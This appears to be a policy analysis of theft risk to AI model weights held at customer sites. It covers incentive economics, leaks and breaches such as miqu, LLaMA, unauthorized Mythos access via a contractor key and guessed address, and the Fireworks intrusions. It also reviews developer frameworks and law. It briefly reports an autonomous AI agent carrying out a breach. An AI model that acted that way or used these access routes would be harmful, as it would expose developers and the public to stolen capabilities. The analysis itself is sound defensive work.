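Nobody could confirm from experience that a site meets such a standard. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.02 percent a year, the developer would need about 15,000 years of operation at individual sites without a theft, which fifty sites would take 300 years to accumulate. It would also have to be sure of noticing every theft. The developer has to estimate the risk instead from the design of the equipment, test attacks and break-ins at similar organizations. RAND's security levels are of limited help because they describe the attackers a site should stop,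 but not how often such attackers will come. The relationship between the number of sites and the total risk is more reliable than any of the absolute numbers. A developer that doubles the number of sites has to halve the risk at each one or accept a higher total.

Someone also has to track the total risk across sites, which the United States failed to do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a statement to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office, reported that the number of laboratories at the highest safety level had grown from 5 before the 2001 terrorist attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. Experts told GAO that every such laboratory has a baseline risk from human error, so the overall risk would rise as laboratories were added, and that new laboratories with less experience would be more dangerous. No agency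 was responsible for assessing the combined risk. GAO recommended in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) that one body be given that job, but the White House's national security staff disagreed, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. Laboratories can also have flaws in common. GAO later testified that a Defense Department laboratory had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The comparison with AI models is imperfect, because a second laboratory accident does new harm, while a second theft of the same weights adds little. A developer can also track the total more easily than the government could, because it approves every site and can add up the risks itself.

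### Why licensees spend too little

Researchers started to realize around 2000 that many security failures came less from technical errors than from wrong incentives, according to *Economics*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*. The people who guard a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. For example, a bank would lose little if thieves copied Claude from its server room.

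Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the licensee $2 million, mostly in legal fees and embarrassment. A better lock and alarm would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of theft at the licensee's site by 0.1 percentage points. This reduction is worth $1 million a year to the developer but only $2,000 a year to the licensee, so a licensee that considers only its own interests will not buy the lock and alarm.

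Economists have studied a more hopeful version of this problem. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, and people tend to contribute too little because they hope others will pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the shortfall depends on how the contributions combine. Under his "weakest-link" rule, everybody gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. People then have much less reason to leave the work to others, because nobody can make up for a person who does too little. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported the theory.

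Protecting weights looks like a weakest-link good, since the weights are only as safe as the least secure site. Hirshleifer found that people tend to contribute to such goods voluntarily, but his result depends on contributors suffering from their own neglect. People who live behind a city wall, for example, have a good reason to maintain their part of it. A licensee has less reason to protect the weights, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

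In Varian's model in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, contributors with different benefits and costs each increase their effort until the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost. Nobody goes further than the least willing contributor, because extra effort by one is useless if another's stays low. The contributor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines the reliability of the whole system. Adding contributors makes no difference if they are all identical, but if their costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive, which makes the system less reliable.

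Each additional licensee adds an independent chance of theft, and it may also be the least willing so far to guard the model. Varian's result also suggests choosing licensees by how much they would lose from a theft. A defense ministry that used the model in secret work would probably guard it better than a retailer with the same budget.

Weak sites can also reduce the developer's reason to protect its own buildings. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this effect with two airlines that can screen their own passengers' bags but not the bags transferred from each other. Screening costs 185 and removes a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000, so it saves an expected 200 and is worth buying. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10 percent chance that one of its bags will destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only an expected 180, which is less than it costs. Each airline will therefore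 screen only if it expects the other to.

In the same way, a measure that removed a 1 percent risk of theft from the developer's data center would be worth $10 million a year if the model were safe everywhere else. If fifty customers' sites had a combined risk of 22 percent, the measure would be worth only $7.8 million, because in 22 percent of cases the model would be stolen from a customer anyway. The view that extra copies add little risk relies on the same reasoning. If a developer accepts that reasoning for a bank's copy, its licensees could use it too, and protection would weaken everywhere.

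One remedy is to make the licensee pay for the damage from a theft only if it fell short of a set standard of care. This negligence rule works better than strict liability, which makes a party pay whatever the circumstances. Varian shows that strict liability is generally not enough for a weakest-link good, because everyone has to make an effort and a party that can expect full compensation has no reason to. A contract could, for instance, make the bank responsible for the room and the vendor for the software.

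Holding a site liable also requires knowing that the weights were stolen there. Kunreuther and Heal note that after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where the bag had come from. Stolen weights would be even harder to trace, because every site has the same file. The developer could mark each copy with tiny changes, but a thief might remove those marks by retraining the model. Even if the developer traced the theft, few licensees could pay $1 billion.

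Prevention is more practical than suing a licensee afterward. Kunreuther and Heal suggest outside inspections combined with insurance, and an airline association whose members refuse bags from airlines that do not screen. A developer can enforce its standard more simply, by withholding the weights until a site passes inspection. It can also pay for protection that the licensee would not buy. In the example of the lock and alarm, the developer would spend $100,000 and gain $1 million, even if the bank contributed nothing.

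## What the record of leaks and break-ins shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts of weights, but it evidently did not count cases in which people published weights that a developer had given them in confidence. Two such leaks, and several break-ins at AI companies in 2026, are the closest available evidence of how outside holders lose models.

### Leaks by people who had permission

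An unpublished model from the French developer Mistral AI leaked in January 2024 without a break-in. Mistral had given a few customers early access to the model, which had 70 billion parameters. On or about January 28, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user advertised them on the message board 4chan the same day.

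Within days of the leak, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for releasing a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had finished the main stage of the model's training in late September 2023, on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, so customers had held the weights for at most four months before the leak.

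Mensch had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but if his remark was accurate, Mistral had done little to prevent it. The case would then be weaker evidence about customers who are bound by strict contracts or never see the file. The leaked copy ran on other people's computers, so the customer must have held the weights in a form that its staff could read. At four bits per parameter, a model of this size takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. The largest open-weight models are now about forty times bigger, but an employee with read access to one could still carry it out on a portable hard drive.

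The compression and the watermark did little to limit the damage. Somebody soon converted the files back to an uncompressed format. The watermark may have helped Mistral work out which customer the copy came from, although Mensch did not say so. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked for the model's removal, and others promised to upload it again or share it by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Mistral didn't fight this. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch only joked that the poster "might consider attribution".

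Mistral considered the model old, but it was still better than most of what people could download for free. The Decoder reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests, and that on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher. This weakens the view that extra copies add little risk, because a developer may regard a model as outdated when it is preparing a better one, while everyone else compares it with the free models.

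The leak also weakens the argument that a bank or a manufacturer has little reason to steal a model. Even if the company has no motive, one of its employees might. The person who leaked miqu worked for a company that had been trusted with early access, and apparently acted out of enthusiasm and against the employer's interests.

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model even faster. It announced the model in late February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a license that barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan. Meta asked some websites to take down copies, but the model kept spreading, and hobbyists were soon running it on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and Mistral later built the miqu model from it.

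Meta has not publicly named whoever leaked LLaMA, whereas Mistral traced its leak to a customer within days. The number of recipients may partly explain the difference. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an entry in a database of AI risks, warns that giving more people access makes a leak more likely and its source harder to identify. Meta was also giving weights to researchers at many institutions and preparing to be more open, so its selection of recipients was hardly a strict security barrier.

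Both cases make it plausible that an employee will leak a model from a customer-run site where staff can read the weights. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody has published a count of the customers that received unpublished weights and kept them safe. A fair estimate would include every developer whose customers did not leak. People remember Mistral's early customers only because one of them leaked, so a rate based on those customers alone would overstate the risk. For example, if Mistral had five early customers and one leaked within four months, that rate would be 20 percent per site every four months.

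### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic lost control over who could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most restricted models, on April 7, 2026, the day it announced the model. It opened the model that day to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. A handful of people in a private Discord group also got in that day, and they still had access when Bloomberg reported it two weeks later.

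The group relied on two suppliers. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. According to Tom's Hardware, a criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, a free software tool, and a second group, Lapsus$, used this to break into Mercor and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data.

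This was unauthorized use of the model, not theft of its weights. The group sent questions to Mythos on computers it did not control and could keep only the answers. Anthropic could end the access by closing an account or changing a key. The company told reporters it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

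Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, appears to describe the same episode. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic admitted that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

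David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access and every new partner made a leak more likely. His reasoning is consistent with risk adding up across many sites, but the incident is poor evidence for it because none of the 40 is known to have let the group in. The weak point was a supplier that Anthropic needed for its own work and would have needed even if it had admitted only one company. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which is a guess.

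The incident is better evidence that developers can overlook people who have access and be slow to notice misuse. Jake Williams, an expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), thought it significant that Anthropic had not detected the group itself. Anthropic runs the service and can log every request, but at a customer-run site it would depend on the licensee's logs. However, copying several terabytes should be easier to notice than a few extra questions, which look much like ordinary use, if anybody is watching the network.

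Something similar could easily happen at customers' sites, because some of the logins that a bank gives to programmers, consultants and outside firms will end up with people who shouldn't have them. At a vendor-run site, those people should again only be able to use the model without permission, but at a customer-run site, a stolen administrator login could expose the weights.

### Break-ins at developers

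AI developers have also lost secrets, so it would be unfair to compare customers' sites with a perfectly secure headquarters. In May 2026, TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, stole about 450 code repositories from Mistral. The group had planted malware in TanStack, a collection of free software that programmers download more than 177 million times a week, and the malware collected passwords and keys from their computers. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group offered the files for $25,000 or less, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything within a week if nobody bought it.

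The hackers said they had 5 gigabytes of internal code for training, testing and delivering models. Mistral confirmed that they had entered a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software packages it gives to customers. It denied that they had reached its core code, its hosted services or its research environments. Five gigabytes is too little to hold a large model, since even miqu would take up seven times as much. The code could still be valuable to a rival, as Thiergart's warning about training methods suggests.

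Anthropic exposed some of its source code by leaving a debugging file in a routine software update. It also revealed the existence of Mythos before the announcement by leaving details in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Neither mistake involved model weights.

These cases give some support to the view that thieves already have other targets. An attacker who can steal code from a developer might also be able to reach the weights. However, no public case involves the theft of a leading closed model's finished weights from its developer. Weights are larger than code, and usually fewer people have access to them, since a typical programmer needs the code on a laptop every day but may never need the weights there.

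### The Fireworks breaches

The breach most similar to a theft of weights from an outside holder happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others. Its more than 10,000 customers include the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, but customers can also train their own versions, which they may want to keep secret.

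On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. It first told customers that the intruder had reached keys and tokens stored in a limited number of accounts, and that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On November 9, it said the intruder had also reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" in some of those accounts (David 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

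A second break-in came through one of Fireworks' suppliers. On October 23, attackers compromised a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to enter Fireworks' development systems. 杨 (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and saw no further successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after October 25. A customer that had carefully checked Fireworks might never have heard of that cloud company.

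It is unclear how serious the loss of weights was. "Incomplete" could mean models that were still in training or only parts of files, and Fireworks has not confirmed that the intruder copied them. If the customers had started from open-weight models, most of the contents of those files may already have been public. Still, the case shows that a company whose business is running models can fail to keep an intruder out of its customers' weights and can take a month to discover the intrusion.

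The attackers probably wanted access to AI models, not the weights. Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group that steals such access and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. The security company Mandiant has seen victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). For such a group, a stolen login is more useful than stolen weights, because the victim supplies the chips and pays for the electricity. Ordinary criminals who break into a customer's site may therefore just use the model there, but they might also come across the weights and try to sell them.

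The effects spread to companies that had trusted Fireworks. Uber says an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' license data, and that its alerts never went off. Cursor says attackers used a stolen key it had issued to Fireworks to find more of its passwords. They used one of these to plant a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, in Cursor's online marketplace on October 29. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the tampered version was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers. David cautions that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all of this.

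A licensee may store passwords for the developer's systems, or share a contractor with another licensee, so that one break-in makes the next easier even if the machines holding the weights have no flaw in common. Treating each site's risk as independent would miss these connections.

Hugging Face, where miqu first appeared, had a break-in in July 2026. The company said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). This leaves open whether the agent copied anything private. The use of an agent matters more for customers' sites, because a criminal group that relies on human experts has to choose which sites they work on, whereas a group with capable agents could try to break into fifty at once.

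### Software that customers run themselves

There is much more experience with ordinary business software that some customers run themselves and the supplier runs for others. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents inside an organization, comes in both forms. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in the version that customers install on their own servers. Microsoft had issued a fix on July 8, but the attackers got around it, and Microsoft did not release complete fixes until about July 21. The Dutch company Eye Security found around 400 compromised systems. Microsoft said the flaws did not affect the version it runs in the cloud.

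The victims included the US Department of Energy, which oversees the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The department said the damage was minimal, partly because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud. For other victims, installing the fix was not always enough, because attackers had stolen cryptographic keys from some servers and could return after the update unless the owner also replaced the keys.

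The case supports the view that customer-run sites are more exposed to network attacks. Microsoft could protect its own service directly, while thousands of customers had to learn of the problem, install the fixes and look for intruders. A connected AI Factory should be closer to the cloud version in this respect, because AWS installs the updates itself. However, SharePoint servers are often reachable from the internet so that employees can use them from home, and a machine holding model weights doesn't need to be that accessible.

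Vendors' own systems also fail. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to read email in its cloud. A US government review counted 22 organizations and more than 500 people among the victims, who could not have prevented the theft by improving their own security. A shared flaw of this kind could give attackers access to every vendor-run site. Microsoft is one of the three cloud companies that host Claude.

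Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 12,000 confirmed breaches, found that a third party played a part in 30 percent of them, twice the previous year's share. This figure doesn't measure how likely a partner is to lose what it holds, because it includes flaws in suppliers' software as well as break-ins at suppliers, and it leaves out organizations that avoided a breach.

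Verizon also found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws it studied in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access gateways, and that the typical fix took 32 days. In the earlier example, fifty sites waited an average of one week for an update, which would be a good result for customer-run sites.

Verizon's 2024 edition attributed about 35 percent of breaches to people inside the organization, but most of them had made mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Staff are unlikely to email several terabytes of weights by accident, but an administrator might copy them to a poorly protected backup or leave a storage system open to the internet. Deliberate thefts made up a much smaller share, and most involved personal or business records, which are easier to sell than an AI model. The miqu leak, though only one case, is therefore more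 relevant to theft by a licensee's staff than these percentages are.

### Thefts that would stay secret

The public knows about miqu and LLaMA because the people who took them published them. An intelligence agency or a rival company would keep a stolen model secret. The record therefore contains mostly leaks by enthusiasts and break-ins by criminals who wanted money, and hardly anything on the thieves who could gain most from a leading model. There is no public case of a cloud company or a government copying a model that it hosted, but successful copying would probably have stayed secret.

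Victims may not know that an intruder has reached their weights. Fireworks took about a month to discover this, with professional investigators already at work. A customer that found signs of a break-in at its site might decide not to tell the developer, especially if the contract made the customer liable. Public reports also lag behind events. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers incidents only up to July 15, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi.

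Vendor-run installations have almost no track record. Google has offered its disconnected version of Gemini since August 2025, and no theft from such a site had become public by early December 2026. Amazon announced Claude on customers' premises only that week. The attacks on protected chips took place in laboratories, and nobody has reported a model stolen from a customer's site this way.

A few years without a known theft would be weak evidence that the sites are secure. If ten sites operate for a year without a theft, the yearly risk at each could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence and assuming that the sites are alike and independent. If the developer would notice only half of all thefts, that limit rises to about 52 percent. With a hundred sites and perfect detection, the limit would fall to about 3 percent, but a risk that high at each site would still mean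 a 95 percent chance of at least one theft a year across all hundred.

For now, the cases are more useful for comparing kinds of site than for estimating the values in the formulas for aggregate risk. They give good reason to expect more thefts by staff where staff can read the weights, and more network break-ins where licensees install their own updates. No leak so far has shown whether a determined licensee could open a vendor's sealed machine, or how often one would try.

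## Which models to install, at which sites and at how many

A developer can limit the risk of theft from customers' sites by choosing which models it installs, whose buildings they go into and how many sites it accepts. Developers have commented publicly on the models and the buildings, but not on the number of sites.

### The models on offer

An AWS customer with an AI Factory can run Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku on its own premises. Wheatley writes that Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, is offered in only a limited number of regions. Cornelißen writes that access to it depends on the country. In *Claude On Premises*, KBY Technologies (2026) found no list of those countries and no price.

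AWS and Anthropic also decide when a site gets a new model. Cornelißen reports that sites get new models at the same time as AWS's ordinary Regions. Many sites will therefore hold recent models, and a thief could steal one before open-weight models match it.

Fable's limited availability may have reasons other than preventing theft. AWS (2026) says Anthropic has made Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", which brings extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS told customers that Anthropic required it to keep their inputs and outputs for 30 days and to allow human review. Those requirements are hard to reconcile with an AI Factory, which customers buy to keep their data in the building. Export rules could also explain why access depends on the country.

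Anthropic is willing to have Fable run in a restricted environment when AWS controls the building. AWS has offered Fable 5.1 since September 1 in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work and regulated industries (AWS, 2026).

Neither Amazon nor the press lists Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, among those available on-site, but nobody has publicly ruled it out. Excluding Mythos may do little to reduce the risk, because Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable. If those safeguards are mostly separate programs that check requests and answers, a thief could run the weights without them. A stolen copy of Fable 5.2 would then be about as dangerous as a stolen copy of Mythos 5.2, so a developer that wants to keep Mythos's abilities off customers'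 premises would also have to keep Fable off them.

OpenAI's on-site offering is less clear, because AWS doesn't name the models. On December 1, OpenAI gave eligible AWS customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, through Bedrock. Bedrock also delivers models to AI Factories, but models in the cloud service don't automatically become available on-site. AWS says it works with the developers of closed models to "validate and enable model availability", so OpenAI can presumably keep GPT-6 Cyber out of customers' buildings.

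### Limits on the model

Keeping the most capable models off customers' premises would prevent the thefts that could do the most harm. The weakest-site claim supports this limit, because one careless site could lose such a model. The view that extra copies add little also supports it, because that view does not hold for models well ahead of anything free. The limit would disadvantage customers who need the strongest model but cannot send their data out, such as a power company that wants to find flaws in its control software before attackers do.

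This limit fails if the developer misjudges what a model can do, for example because its testers miss an ability that a thief later brings out with further training. A rule based on rank is also unstable, because today's best model will be second best in a few months without being any safer. The developer would do better to exclude models with dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, until defenders have had time to prepare.

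A developer could also wait to install each model until open-weight models have nearly caught up with it. A thief would then gain almost no lead, so this is the natural policy for anyone who thinks that extra copies add little. If Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag is right, customers would get a model about four months old and might not want to pay for something no better than a free download. Some would still pay because they want a vendor to run everything or because the best free models are Chinese. The developer would have to hold new releases back from these sites, whereas AWS now supplies them as they appear in its Regions.

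Waiting for open-weight models to catch up fails if they have done so on public benchmarks but not on private ones or in dangerous fields such as biology. The wait could also become very long if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models.

Supplying a smaller model is the simplest of these limits. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, may be good enough for sorting documents or answering customers' questions, and a thief would gain less from it than from Fable. Supporters of the weakest-site claim and people who think extra copies add little risk could both accept this policy. Customers would get weaker results on difficult work such as programming, one of the main uses Amazon advertises for on-site Claude.

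However, a model's size is a poor guide to the danger of installing it. Developers keep improving their small models, often by training them on larger models' answers, so next year's small model may do what this year's large one can. Small models are also easier to steal because their files are smaller.

### Limits on the sites

Those who accept the weakest-site claim would require every site to meet the security level its model needs. For a model that criminals would want, that might be SL3. Guards and inspections at each site cost money, so a bank with a few racks may decide not to install the model.

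A checklist of basic security measures may not be enough to protect a model at a customer's site. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives such measures for models in use, including encrypting the weights, keeping them on secure servers and granting access by role. These are sensible anywhere, but a customer that runs its own site decides who has which role. A more demanding standard can also fail, because an inspector sees the site on only one day and because a standard strict enough for ten sites may be too lax for fifty.

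The developer can deal with that problem directly by capping the number of sites and adding no more once it has used up its risk budget. The weakest-site claim supports a cap because any new site could be the least secure so far. Those who trust sealed equipment have less reason to want a cap, but they should still ask how many sites a shared flaw would expose to theft.

A cap on the number of sites could force the developer to turn away a well-run hospital because fifty less careful customers signed up first. The developer could reserve places for the most secure applicants, but its sales staff would rather give them to those that pay the most. A cap would also give customers a reason to share sites, as AWS already allows. Sharing would leave fewer buildings to guard but let more people into each.

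The cap is only as reliable as the risk estimates used to set it. If a developer estimates the risk at each site as 0.02 percent when the true figure is 0.2 percent, the cap will allow about ten times as much risk as the developer intended.

If security depends on sealed equipment, it makes sense to allow only installations that the vendor runs. This rule would prevent leaks like Mistral's and let the vendor install security fixes at every site at once. But customers would have to let the vendor keep control of the machines, and some buy on-site equipment precisely to avoid that kind of dependence. The rule would fail if thieves found a flaw in the shared equipment, or if a licensee gave an expert enough time alone with it.

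Limiting installations to certain countries and sectors helps reduce the risk that a licensee will take the weights for itself. A developer can refuse to install copies in countries whose governments would use force against a data center or send their intelligence services into it. It can also favor sectors that a theft would harm, since they have more reason to guard the model. However, limits by country exclude many trustworthy organizations. Location is also only a rough guide to risk, because a server room in a friendly country may be badly run, and a less friendly government may come to power after the equipment is installed.

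A sensible policy would exclude models above a set level of ability, since their theft would do the most damage. It would install the rest only at vendor-run sites, which protects them against most network attacks, and cap the number of sites to limit how many rooms an expert with special equipment could attack.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic no longer has a public rule specifically for models installed on other organizations' premises. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026, does not contain that requirement. In it, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, but warns that "specifics may change".

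The policy recommends stronger security for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND's SL4 measures bar third parties from any access to the weights, so a developer that followed this recommendation could not put such a model at a customer-run site. A vendor-run site might qualify, but only if the equipment kept the licensee out and AWS, also a third party, had no access either.

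In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, reviewed the rewritten policy when it appeared in February. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones, and that an escape clause had already made the old promises conditional. They initially disliked the change but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. For customers' sites, though, the old wording was useful because outsiders could ask Anthropic to show how a given partner met the standard.

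The remaining safeguards are mostly procedural. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to check that they fit the policy. The officer presumably reviewed the agreement with AWS, but the policy has no specific standard for a site in a customer's building. Such a standard may be among the unpublished requirements that Amazon says AWS meets.

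Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its protections and any important departures from them. The report may leave out the names of organizations Anthropic works with. The policy doesn't require it to give the number of customer sites, or the type of installation and the models at each, although it could do so without helping a thief choose a target. Williams and Freund note that the new system relies largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

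One of the policy's procedures could restrain a developer that thinks extra copies add little risk. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. A developer uses the same reasoning if it installs a model because thieves could get something similar elsewhere. It is unclear whether a new group of customers' sites would trigger the procedure, but applying it there would make someone outside the sales process examine the argument.

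The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework linked its recommendations more closely to RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 offers no assurance against insiders, so a site could meet Google's recommendation for a model with dangerous hacking skills even if the licensee's administrators could copy the model.

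The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for security controls on models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability, but it does not define those controls by RAND's levels. None of the three companies' frameworks limits how many places may hold a model's weights.

Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any significantly better protection that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost. The first developer to publish such a cap could therefore put some pressure on Anthropic to follow. But Anthropic could reply that a cap would cost it more, because it has more customers waiting.

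### Official rules on where weights are kept

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating copies at customers' sites. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. In its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to account for all stored copies of a model's weights, on every device and at every location, for example by keeping a secure internal register.

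The register would contain the information a developer needs to calculate its aggregate theft risk, although the code does not require it to do so. The register would also be worth stealing, because it would list the location of every copy.

The code also covers much of the protection that sealed equipment is supposed to provide. Signatories should encrypt stored weights and protect them while the model runs, for instance with confidential computing and attestation. They should restrict physical access to the machines and have the premises inspected for unauthorized people and devices. If the machines are in a customer's building, the contract has to give the developer or vendor a right to inspect. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims, so a company could argue that tamper sensors make some inspections unnecessary.

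The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption reflects the view that extra copies add little risk, but it applies only once a freely available model is better. A developer that installs a model when open-weight models have "nearly" caught up would still have to protect it. The code sets no maximum number of sites.

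California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developers. The largest must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a security level, require a register or mention customers' premises, so its effect depends on what each developer writes. Anthropic covers such legal duties in a separate document, so its scaling policy is not a complete account of its obligations.

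SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts a theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. If a model were stolen from a bank's server room, the developer might not have to report the theft under this requirement until somebody had used the model to hurt people. The state would then learn of the theft too late to warn other sites with the same equipment.

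### A worked decision

The following example uses invented numbers to show how these limits interact. A developer is considering three models. Open-weight models already match the first, and the second is six months ahead of open-weight models. The developer restricts the third because of its hacking ability.

The developer sets a separate limit on the theft risk that customers' sites may add. It accepts 1 percent a year for the model with the six-month lead and 0.1 percent a year for the restricted model, whose theft it expects to do far more harm. It sets no limit for the matched model, because a thief could download an equally good one.

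All the sites are vendor-run, and there is a 0.3 percent chance a year that thieves find and use a flaw that opens all of them. Each site also has a risk of its own. If the developer trusts the hardware to withstand an expert who is alone with it, it puts that risk at 0.01 percent a year. If it doesn't, security depends much more on the licensee's guards and staff, and the figure is 0.1 percent. The formula for sites with a common flaw then gives these results:

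| Sites | Hardware | Chance of a theft in a year | Matched model | Model six months ahead | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Trusted | 0.35% | Install | Install | Refuse |
| 5 | Not trusted | 0.8% | Install | Install | Refuse |
| 50 | Trusted | 0.8% | Install | Install | Refuse |
| 50 | Not trusted | 5.2% | Install | Refuse | Refuse |

The budget for the model that is six months ahead would cover 70 sites with trusted hardware and only 7 without. A developer could therefore install that model at five sites either way, but at fifty only if it trusts the hardware. A developer that isn't sure about the hardware could start with seven sites and add more if independent experts fail to break into the equipment.

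The restricted model exceeds its risk budget even at a single site, because the common flaw alone creates three times the permitted risk. To install it at five sites, the developer would have to trust the hardware and believe that thieves would exploit a common flaw no more than once in 2,000 years. No test could establish such a low rate for equipment released this year.

If the model with the six-month lead stays in place without updates, only thefts in the first six months matter much. At fifty sites with untrusted hardware, the risk of such a theft is about 2.6 percent, still well over the budget. If the vendor keeps replacing the model with one that has the same lead, the risk is the full 5.2 percent every year.

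The matched model is also less safe to install than the table suggests. Suppose it is level with open-weight models on public benchmarks but four months ahead in practice. In that time, the chance of it being stolen from fifty sites with untrusted hardware would be about 1.8 percent. That would exceed the 1 percent limit if the developer applied the limit to this model as it does to the other model with a lead. A cautious developer would therefore allow for errors in measuring how far open-weight models lag before it dropped the limit.

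### The cost of refusing customers

Strict limits also have drawbacks, many of them for customers. A hospital or bank that can't send its data out and can't have Claude on-site may do without a leading model. Its staff would then work more slowly, and its programmers would have less help finding security flaws, while attackers would not face the same restriction.

If a developer refused these customers, many would run an open-weight model instead. Syzov writes that companies increasingly run such models on their own hardware, and that AI Factories put Claude in places that a closed model could not otherwise reach. By refusing, the developer would lose sales without preventing the customers from using AI. It would also lose the chance to shape how they use it, because anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

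The safety part of this argument is weaker than it appears. A bank that runs an open-weight model creates no new theft risk, and few of its employees are likely to use it to build weapons. Anthropic also can't review conversations with Claude in an AI Factory as it can in its own service, because Amazon promises that Anthropic has no access to what customers ask. Claude should still refuse dangerous requests, but its safety advantage over an open-weight model is smaller on-site than in the cloud.

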